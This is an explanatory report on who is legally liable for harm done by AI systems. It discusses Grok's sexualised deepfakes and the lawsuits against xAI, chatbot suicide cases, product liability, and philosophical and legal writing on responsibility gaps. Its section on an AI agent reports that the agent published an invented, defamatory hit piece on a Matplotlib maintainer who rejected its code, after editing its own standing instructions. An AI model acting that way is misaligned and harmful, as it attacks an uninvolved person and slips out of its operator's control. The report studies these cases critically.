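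On 24 December 2025 xAI let all X users tag Grok's account under another person's photograph and ask for changes, which only paying subscribers could do before. People soon asked Grok to put women into bikinis, and then into more revealing clothes and sexual poses. Some of the photographs were of girls. Most chatbots would have shown the results only to the user, but Grok's account posted them as public replies, where the woman in the photograph, her friends and her employer could all find them.

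Regulators in Britain, France and India warned X in the first days of January that they might act. Meanwhile, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported record engagement, and a day later xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, according to Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities*.

On 8 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and Grok replied to other users with a link to subscribe. Researchers cited by Berger Montague estimated that Grok was still producing about 1,500 sexualised fakes an hour the next day. A paywall may deter some offenders, since it ties their requests to a payment card, but it also meant xAI was charging for a feature it knew people were abusing. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

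California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). The same day, X's safety account announced that Grok's account could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The people suing xAI allege that this change applied only in some countries and had no effect in the United States. Later that month, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to xAI, and they evidently saw no conflict between blaming users and blaming the company. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2026), they told xAI to stop Grok from producing such images, delete the existing ones, and act against the users who had asked for them.

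The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The Center's total is higher partly because it covered more days and included men and children.

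The figure for children is half a percent of all the images, so it must rest on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could have moved it by about a fifth in either direction. Neither organisation was counting crimes, and many of the pictures showed adults in swimwear, which may be cruel without being an offence. Still, the practical weakness of prosecuting only users is the number of pictures the police would have to trace. If just 1% of the three million were criminal, there would have been 30,000 from 11 days of one chatbot's output.

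### The lawsuits against xAI

Apart from criminal investigations of AI companies in Paris and Florida, most attempts to hold providers responsible have been civil. The mother of one of Elon Musk's children was among the first to sue xAI, in mid-January 2026 (AP News, 2026). The company's name has changed during the litigation. It became part of Musk's company SpaceX in February, was renamed SpaceXAI in July, and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report calls it xAI.

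A class action followed in a federal court in San José, California, on 23 January. The first plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, alleges that she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and woke the next day to find that Grok had publicly posted a version of it in a revealing bikini. She says she reported it several times a day, and that more than 100 people had seen it by the time X removed it on the third day. She is suing xAI, not the user who made the request. Even if the police found the user, the Take It Down Act might not help her, because its definition requires more nudity than a bikini picture usually shows.

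The plaintiffs say xAI neglected five precautions that they describe as standard in the industry:

- removing sexual and abusive images from the training data, which makes a model less likely to produce them;
- red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a system misbehave before its release;
- software that refuses a suspicious request before the model starts work;
- a system prompt that forbids fake sexual images of real people;
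- a second program that inspects each finished picture before anyone sees it.

The fourth item is the easiest to check, because xAI publishes its system prompts. In one, xAI told Grok that, in the absence of other instructions, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content". Another prohibited CSAM but did not mention fake images of adults. Failing to prohibit something is not the same as ordering it, so the plaintiffs go too far when they conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make whatever adult content a user requested. Still, xAI wrote the "no restrictions" instruction, and no user could have changed it.

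Berger Montague bring eleven claims on these facts. Two treat Grok as a defective product. Others accuse xAI of negligence, public nuisance, invasion of privacy, defamation, unfair business practices and causing emotional distress. Some of the claims look weaker than others. The plaintiffs say xAI used their likenesses to sell Grok, for which California law provides at least $750 per person. But xAI did not put these women in an advertisement, so they have to argue that Grok's public replies worked like one. For defamation, they have to show that the pictures gave a false impression. Anyone who saw a picture under Grok's name, below the request for it, would have known it was fake, so this claim may depend on people who saw it without that context.

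The complaint also quotes Grok's replies to the first plaintiff, which said that it had not made the picture and could not edit images. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, cautions that such statements by a chatbot are inherently unreliable. The replies show that the woman got no useful help, but they don't show what xAI's staff knew.

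By the summer the case had four plaintiffs, and the two sides were disputing where it should be heard. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to transfer the case to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. xAI says the three plaintiffs who use X accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. The fourth has no known X account. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, and police arrested him on CSAM charges. If she never agreed to the terms, they presumably don't bind her, just as they don't bind the people in the pictures Harwood allegedly made.

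### The Tennessee teenagers and Stability AI

Three Tennessee teenagers brought the second California class action in March. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that women from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined them in July. All five allege that men they knew used AI to turn photographs of them as minors into CSAM. They accuse xAI of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking ventures.

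The last two claims are based on criminal law. Federal statutes allow victims of certain child-exploitation and trafficking offences to sue for damages, so a jury might have to decide, on the lower civil standard of proof, whether a company committed one of these offences. The trafficking statute also allows claims against those who profited from a venture that they should have known was involved in trafficking, even if they did not.

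The Wyoming woman's allegations seriously challenge the idea that punishing users is enough. According to the complaint, her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. If that figure is right, xAI had many chances to notice him. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. She alleges that xAI sent a single report about her, without the images or the man's internet address, and did not supply the address even after officials asked for it several times. The police eventually searched his devices and charged him, but he died two days later, so no court will convict him.

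In July the Tennessee plaintiffs also sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that the app used against them relied on Stability AI's image tools. The company releases its models for anyone to download, and users can remove the restrictions, so the pen comparison ought to fit it better than it fits xAI. But a developer still chooses the training data. In 2022 Stability AI said it had filtered sexual material out of the data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and some users complained of censorship. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and other institutions found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual and other adult content than version 2 did. Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says the company removed its guardrails because they had made the model unpopular. Stability AI says it has robust safeguards and that safety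 is a top priority. If Martin is right about the reason, the company already knew how to reduce the problem, which is stronger evidence against it than offenders' use of its model.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, in their own state courts. They are the first US states to sue over the images, and SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia might do so, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states rely on consumer-protection law and allege that the companies promised safeguards that did not exist or did not work. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, a court order against further violations, and any profits the companies made from them. Oregon also calls some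 of the companies' practices "unconscionable".

A claim of deception avoids the hardest question in this area, which is who is responsible for the pictures. A company that misleads customers about its safeguards has broken the law even if the users alone are responsible for the pictures, so a win for the states on that ground would not establish that xAI was responsible for them.

The states also make allegations about what the companies knew, which could matter more. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said SpaceX had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Oregon points to the companies' reports of suspected child exploitation, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. It also alleges that of more than 135,000 reports xAI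 has made since 2025, fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. The increase is ambiguous, because a company that looks harder for abuse will also report more of it. But xAI can hardly claim it didn't know people were misusing its services when it was reporting that misuse to the authorities.

xAI blames the users. In a statement to Silverman, it said that "bad actors" had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, that it had responded promptly, and that anyone who tries to make such material should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law". It also said its software now screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and checks every output afterwards. If xAI can do that in November, it is natural to ask why it could not have done so the previous December. US federal courts do not let a plaintiff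 use later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, since companies might then be afraid to make any. They can admit the improvements to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes it.

Both states' complaints draw heavily on the same newspaper investigations, so they do not independently confirm the earlier lawsuits. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

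### When the user is the victim

xAI can at least point to a user who asked for each picture. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the user was the person who died.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised and dependent relationship, and that the company had designed its product to keep young people talking. No person wrote the chatbot's messages, and the only human in the conversation was a child who had not tried to harm anyone else.

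Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Garcia's account was true, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

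Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of service, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its protections.

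Blaming the user is much less persuasive here, because the user OpenAI said had broken its rules was a boy in distress, whereas xAI says this about people who set out to hurt someone else. Under Swiss press law, when prosecutors cannot reach an author, responsibility passes to the next party in line. By that logic, the next candidate in these cases would be the provider.

The victims' own part in their deaths still raises a problem of causation. The rule in *Kennedy* would not settle it, since neither boy was an adult. American civil courts have also traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions such as where the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. Intent is a further obstacle in criminal law. Encouraging suicide is a crime in many countries, but in England the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to encourage it. A company that simply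 failed to stop a conversation probably had no such intent, however badly it behaved. These two cases are therefore the best argument for holding providers responsible in some way, but they are a rather weak argument for convicting them.

### AI as a defective product

Garcia, the Raines and the people suing xAI all rely partly on product liability, which normally doesn't require them to prove what anyone at the company was thinking. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, as when one bottle in a batch contains broken glass. It has a design defect if its design makes every copy too dangerous, which courts often decide by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. A product is also defective if it lacks an adequate warning.

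Grok fits the second category best. The plaintiffs propose alternatives, such as keeping edited pictures out of public replies or enabling Grok to delete a post when the person in it objects. They also plead a manufacturing defect as a fallback. This seems odd for software, since every user gets the same program, but it lets them argue that the product failed to match its design if xAI did not intend Grok to produce such pictures. If xAI did intend it, they can attack the design itself.

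The main legal difficulty is whether words and pictures are products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, because liability would make authors and publishers afraid to share them. It distinguished aircraft navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them more like a compass than a book. A chatbot has something in common with both a book and a chart. In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product when the complaint was about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not when the complaint was about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is sensible but will be hard to apply, because a decision to make a chatbot affectionate is part of its design, yet people experience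 it entirely through what the chatbot writes.

The European Union has settled part of this by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the system's ability to keep learning after its release. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, continues to govern products placed on the market before the new one applies.

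Several of the new rules bear directly on AI:

- The provider cannot reduce what it owes the victim on the ground that another person's act also contributed to the damage. (It can try to recover some of the money from that person.) If the victim was partly at fault, a court may reduce the compensation.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
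- If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, the court can presume either one, provided it is at least likely.
- A company remains responsible for defects that it introduces through updates, or fails to fix with security updates, while the software is under its control.

Under the first rule, xAI's main defence would fail in the cases the directive covers, because a defective image generator is still defective when its user is a criminal. But the directive compensates only death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of private data. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman humiliated by a fake nude could claim if it caused a diagnosed depression, but if she did not become ill, she would have to rely on other laws. Free and open-source software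 supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Software counts as a product, but the directive's preamble excludes mere information, so European courts may face the *Winter* argument as well.

### What the defenders of providers reply

Image editors and chatbots have many lawful uses, and the law has often protected the makers of such tools. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, even though some buyers used them to infringe copyright, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses. This is a good defence for a general-purpose model. But Sony had no contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas xAI handles each request. And in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company can be liable for its customers' infringements if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting them. A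 "spicy" mode is only partly comparable, because advertising nudity is not the same as advertising nudity without consent, and the plaintiffs will have to show that xAI meant to attract customers for the second. Both cases also concerned civil liability for copyright infringement, not criminal liability.

Another reply is that filters block lawful speech, because software can't detect whether the person pictured has consented. The person asking for a bikini picture may be editing a photograph of herself or selling swimwear. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools under the First Amendment in July 2026, days before the law was due to take effect. Fortune (2026) described it as the first such state ban. A federal appeals court has since put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

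This reply carries less weight when misuse is common. The 99%-accurate filter imagined earlier blocked about 100 lawful requests for each criminal one because criminal requests were rare. The Times estimated that at least 41% of the pictures Grok posted were sexualised images of women. If a similar share of requests asks for such images, the same filter would block nearly 70 of them for each request it blocks by mistake. Some of the 70 would be lawful, since the women may have agreed, but the reply is still far weaker for a feature that people use mainly to undress strangers than for a chatbot that writes letters. When Michigan Public carried NPR's report in July, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were both refusing the bikini request, apparently without becoming useless for other purposes.

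The best reply is that none of this proves a crime. Berger Montague repeatedly allege that xAI "knew or should have known" what Grok would do. Either is enough for a negligence claim, but for most serious offences a prosecutor would have to prove actual knowledge, usually by showing what particular people knew. The plaintiffs add that California's unfair competition law does not require them to prove intent or even negligence. A jury could therefore find xAI liable for a badly designed product without finding that anyone who worked there meant to produce any of the pictures or knew about any of them.

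## The case that some AI output leaves no guilty person

If a court cleared xAI over Grok's pictures, the users who asked for them would still be to blame. But for some AI output, nobody is to blame. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a short history of her town council, and the answer includes a bribery conviction that the model invented for one of the councillors. She believes it and forwards it to her neighbours. People now think the councillor is a criminal, but she wanted the truth, and the provider had tested its system and knew nothing about him.

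Panattoni calls such cases "dangerous interactions" with AI, as distinct from "malicious" ones, in which somebody wants the harm. She includes harmful output that a system produces unexpectedly, and false output that an innocent or careless person relies on. A responsibility gap could arise in these cases.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually trace the phrase to *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre in Germany. His argument runs roughly as follows:

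1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
4. The machine cannot take their place, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
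5. Society isn't going to stop using such machines.

Matthias concluded that some harms will have nobody responsible for them, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot solve the problem.

His description of learning machines only partly fits today's chatbots. Most models' parameters stay fixed while people use them, so their output is unpredictable mainly because of the model's complexity and the random choice of tokens. A provider can run the same model thousands of times before releasing it and estimate how often it falsely states that someone has a criminal conviction. The provider can therefore know that the model will make this false claim about someone, even if it can't predict whom.

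Critics mostly reject the idea that responsibility requires someone to predict exactly what a machine will do. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd with his eyes shut cannot predict whom he will hit, but he is still responsible for the death because he knew the shot might kill somebody and had no good reason to fire. A provider that knows its chatbot sometimes invents criminal convictions is also aware of a risk, but it may have a good reason to take it, since the chatbot helps millions of people, and it may have done all it reasonably could to reduce it. If so, there is still no guilty person, but the case looks more like an ordinary accident than a new moral problem.

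*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim is easy to accept for minor harms. When an earthquake destroys a well-built bridge, people repair it and insurers pay without anyone insisting on a culprit. The claim is harder to accept when a system that a company sells for profit has destroyed someone's reputation.

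### Danaher and the retribution gap

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, applied the problem to punishment in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He observes that when somebody causes serious harm, people want that person to suffer for it, and many philosophers and lawyers think they are right to. He argues that as robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to punish the robots or whoever made or used them. But a robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers and users often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor behaved badly enough. In those cases, no court can justly give people the punishment they want.

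Compensation doesn't have this difficulty, because an insurer can pay a victim on somebody else's behalf but cannot take on that person's criminal punishment. A legislature could make every AI provider pay for all the harm its systems do without closing Danaher's gap. He worried that the public might accept a scapegoat, such as the engineer who happened to be closest to the accident, or lose confidence in courts that convicted nobody. He also thought the gap might give an opportunity to people who want the law to abandon retribution.

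Critics most often attack the premise that nobody around the robot deserves blame. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots usually work under people who set their goals and can stop them, and that these people are responsible much as a supervisor is. Others question whether the law should satisfy the wish to punish at all. Steven Kraaijeveld argued in 2020 that this wish is a product of evolution and isn't by itself a good reason to punish anyone. Even if that is true, Danaher could still be right that the public will be angry.

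### Hall on chatbots that encourage terrorism

Jonathan Hall KC found what may be the best legal example of a gap in criminal responsibility while he was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports to Parliament on how the country's terrorism laws are working. He tried out chatbots on Character.AI, including one that presented itself as a leader of Islamic State. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," he wrote in January 2024, in an article quoted by the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He added that it was hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for a chatbot's statements encouraging terrorism.

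Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, considered a private conversation between one person and a chatbot. The user does not commit an offence by encouraging the chatbot, because it isn't human. Only the user sees the chatbot's replies, so nobody has published them to another human being. Without an offence, the developer cannot be guilty of helping with one. A human recruiter who typed the same replies could face a charge such as inviting support for a banned organisation, which does not require publication. The private conversation becomes criminal only if the user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions that would be useful to a terrorist.

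If the chatbot posts on a social network instead, its words reach the public. But to convict the person who prompted it of encouraging terrorism, a prosecutor would have to show that they could predict what it would post and understood the likely effect. Hall thinks that would usually be impossible. One possible exception is a user who asks for the flag of a banned group to show to online friends, because a separate offence covers displaying such images in circumstances that suggest support for the group.

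Developers are even less directly involved in producing the words. English law can punish someone for encouraging or assisting a crime that never happens, but the prosecution would have to prove that the developer intended output of the narrow kind that terrorism law forbids. Hall calls proving this "insuperably difficult". He also doubts that a developer who learns of misuse has a legal duty to stop it. Courts have held that a man who accidentally started a fire with a cigarette had to do something about it, but Hall found no case that applied this rule to a tool for producing words.

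The private conversation falls outside the law partly because of how Parliament worded the offences, and Parliament could reword them. Unpredictable public posts are a harder problem, because rewording the offences won't make a chatbot predictable. An offence could require only that the user knew of a risk, but it might then cover people who were experimenting or writing satire.

Hall knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people, and saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed new laws. The closest case he found was Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Chail had discussed his plan with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received nine years, so someone was guilty of the attempted attack, but no one was guilty of the chatbot's encouragement.

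Hall also warned against making people responsible for everything their audience does. The man who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 was obsessed with a BBC documentary, and Hall thinks it was right that the BBC did not have to censor itself in case someone reacted like that. If Parliament does act, he would prefer an offence of making or supplying software specially designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. A broader offence could catch the maker of a general-purpose model, because the maker may be virtually certain that a few users will produce terrorist content, and English law can treat such certainty as intent.

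Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, answered him in December 2025. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025) accepted that prosecutors face "practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to AI developers, and agreed to include his recommendation in the government's work on AI legislation.

### The Law Commission's examples

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, discussed the wider problem in *AI and the Law* (2025). It says a "liability gap" exists when no human being or company is liable for what an AI system does. The Commission thinks these gaps are most likely with systems that act with little human control and keep adapting. The paper works through imaginary cases and makes no recommendations.

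In one example, a thoroughly tested cleaning robot injures a baby, and nobody can find out why. A negligence claim does not require that the manufacturer could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, and anybody can foresee that a machine moving around a home might hurt a baby. This weakens any defence that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission remarks that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". This is a serious problem for Matthias, whose argument depends on unpredictability excusing people. The parents might still lose a negligence claim, because a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution was not negligent, but a product liability claim might succeed.

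In the Commission's criminal example, a company lets an AI system write to investors. The system adapts its messages to whatever persuades people, which turns out to include false claims. No employee reads the messages before they go out. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to get someone to invest. The company doesn't know that any of the messages is false, and recklessness may be hard to prove if the system did well in testing. Nobody would be guilty, even though the investors lost money to what looks like fraud.

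The example works only while the company remains ignorant, which probably wouldn't be for long, because investors complain when they don't get the returns they expected. If the company leaves the system running after the first few complaints, it is aware of the risk and will struggle to explain why taking it was reasonable. Even before then, a prosecutor could ask what the company had told the system to aim for. Someone who rewards software for every sale and never checks whether its claims are true may well have realised what could happen.

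The Commission also doubts that the law should fill every gap. People often harm each other without anyone being liable, and only some conduct is criminal. The Commission would judge each gap by whether it defeats the purpose of the law in that area.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

A real case of this kind began in February 2026, when an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, proposed a change to Matplotlib, software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent, which used an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub, wanted to make Matplotlib slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the software, rejected the change because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer, *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*). The agent replied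 with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. The agent later posted an apology.

The person who set up the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person called it a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to shared software projects. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and used models from several companies.

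*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) includes the user's explanation. The user had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule, and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. After hearing that people disliked the article, the user told the agent to "act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the article was published.

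The agent also had a file of standing instructions that called it a "scientific programming God", told it to have strong opinions and support free speech, and included the line "Don't stand down." The file's only real rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Nothing in it mentioned Shambaugh or told the agent to attack anyone. It is not certain who wrote all of it, because OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit its own instructions, and the user did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. An agent that rewrites its instructions as it works is much closer to the learning machines Matthias had in mind than an ordinary chatbot is.

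Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, because the research and writing had happened too fast for a person and the style was typical of AI. He put the chance that the user had ordered or approved the article at 20%, and the chance that there was no agent at all at 5%. These are the estimates of one man, the article's target, but he had studied the evidence closely, and he pointed out that the anonymous user's account might be entirely made up.

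If the user ordered the article, the user would be its author and could face a civil defamation claim for any false statement of fact. Some US states also treat defamation as a crime, but the Supreme Court held in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) that states can punish criticism of public officials only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A state statute may go further and require actual knowledge that the statement was false. Harassment is a less likely charge, because such offences usually require an intent to harass and often more than one act.

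If the agent acted alone, a conviction looks almost impossible, because the user had not read the article and so could not have known that it contained false statements. A civil defamation claim would be more promising, since a private person suing in the United States generally has to show only negligence about the truth. Letting a program with these instructions publish unchecked articles about named people seems careless. The claim would still have to rest on the invented facts, because calling someone prejudiced is probably an opinion. The user also controlled the blog after learning about the article, which would make it harder to plead ignorance about leaving it online.

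The other parties face less legal risk. The user switched between providers so that none of them would see everything the agent was doing, and there is no sign that any provider knew about Shambaugh. A civil claimant would first have to find out which company's model wrote the article. OpenClaw's developers might be sued for negligently designing an agent that can rewrite its own instructions, but it is hard to see what crime they could have committed. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it.

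This leaves a gap in criminal law, but only partly because of AI. If a human assistant had written the same article without telling his employer, the employer would not be guilty either. In many places the assistant would not have committed a crime, because legislatures have mostly chosen to leave careless and even malicious insults to the civil courts. An agent that sent a death threat would be more troubling, since that is a crime when a person does it. But a user who had already seen the agent write an attack on a stranger would find it much harder to deny knowing about the risk.

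California makes a similar argument about a company in its civil suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable that OpenAI's agents would do harm such as their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Convicting the AI system

If no human is guilty, a court could in theory convict the AI system itself. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, proposed three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and the system is guilty in only one of them.

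- *Perpetration through another.* Someone deliberately uses the system to commit an offence. The system is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user is guilty.
- *Natural and probable consequence.* The programmer or user did not plan the offence but ought to have foreseen it. A merely careless person is guilty only if there is an offence of negligence that fits. Someone who was already committing a different crime can be guilty of the unplanned one too, as when he programs a robot to rob a bank and it kills a customer.
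- *Direct liability.* The system itself performs the prohibited act and has the required mental element. The humans may be guilty as well.

In Shambaugh's case, the first model would apply if the user ordered the article. If the agent acted alone, the second would probably fail because there is no suitable negligence offence, which leaves direct liability. Hallevy argues that an AI system can have knowledge, because it takes in and processes information, and intent, because it can pursue a goal. This is a very low standard. A spam filter also takes in and processes information, but hardly anyone would say it knows, in the sense that matters for guilt, that an email is fraudulent.

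Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, law professors at the University of Surrey, defended direct liability more carefully in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on cases where an AI system causes the kind of harm that criminal law forbids and nobody can identify a human criminal behind it. They compare AI systems to companies, which courts convict by attributing employees' mental states to them, and they don't claim that either has a mind of its own. Some offences also require no mental element. Legislators could therefore write rules that attribute guilt to an AI system, and Abbott and Sarch think such rules need not violate the principle that punishment must not exceed what the offender deserves. A conviction might deter developers and owners, and would officially condemn the harm to the victim.

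Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decided against punishing AI itself, because doing so would require radical changes to the law and might weaken people's understanding of guilt or encourage demands for AI rights. They found that smaller changes could bring most of the benefits. A legislature could create offences for people who negligently design, test or operate AI systems, require someone to be responsible for each system, and broaden civil liability.

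The usual purposes of punishment mostly support their decision, and they count against Hallevy's direct liability too:

- Retribution fails because software doesn't suffer in any way that we know of, so deleting it gives the victim's family nothing that a guilty person's punishment would.
- Deterrence works only on somebody who fears the penalty. Retraining a model may change its behaviour, but it does so without a trial. The threat of losing a valuable model might deter its owner, though a fine on the owner would do that more directly.
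- Incapacitation is easier, since an engineer can switch a system off. Hallevy suggests deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty, and a period out of use as the equivalent of prison. But an order to a company to withdraw its product would have the same effect. If people have already downloaded the model, convicting one copy does nothing about the others.
- Rehabilitation would amount to repairing the software, which a regulator can order without calling it guilty.
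- Public condemnation is the most plausible benefit. Some victims may want a court to declare that they suffered a wrong. They might feel less satisfied on learning that the court had blamed a computer program and that the people who profited from it had gone home.

The punishment would also barely affect someone like the user in Shambaugh's case, because anyone who has kept a copy of the agent's files can start it again under a different name.

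Faqir (2025), in *ChatGPT in the Dock*, argues that traditional criminal law cannot deal with systems like ChatGPT, and suggests that lawmakers might need the concept of an "artificial actor". But he also stresses that ChatGPT has no will and cannot tell right from wrong, which is a good reason not to convict it. His practical proposals, which mainly concern the duties of developers and operators, are more persuasive.

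The Law Commission considered giving some AI systems legal personality, which would let them own property and be sued. It noted that legislators have extended personality to unusual things, including a river in New Zealand. Personality might fill liability gaps, but it might also turn AI systems into "liability shields" for their developers. A company could have an AI "person" with no money run a risky service, leaving victims with no one to sue who could pay damages. The Commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change.

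### Duties on people

Most critics of the gap would rather regulate the people who build and run AI systems. The law already does something similar with dangerous animals, which cannot be guilty of a crime. In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a woman in a San Francisco apartment hallway. As Just Security recounts, their keeper, Marjorie Knoller, had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents of the dogs being out of control or threatening. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that awareness of endangering someone's life was enough for second-degree murder, even without an intent to kill. Her conviction eventually stood, although she could not have predicted what the dogs would do that day.

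The rule applies quite well to someone who keeps running an AI agent after it has done serious harm. It applies less well to a first incident, or to harm that isn't physical, because criminal law rarely punishes carelessness with words.

A duty to supervise may also fall on the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had done her job badly, but people are not good at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the driving. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, and Danaher had much the same fear about scapegoats.

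Legislators can reduce that danger by assigning duties in advance. Hall points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, much of which moves criminal liability away from the drivers of self-driving cars and makes the companies behind the systems responsible for safety. Corporate criminal liability might also help, but a court usually has to find a person whose state of mind it can attribute to the company, so it may not help if nobody had a guilty state of mind.

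Liability is easier to assign in civil law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has examined AI-related harm under English private law. The group concludes that people and businesses can be liable for such harm in a range of situations, even though an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be responsible for anything itself.

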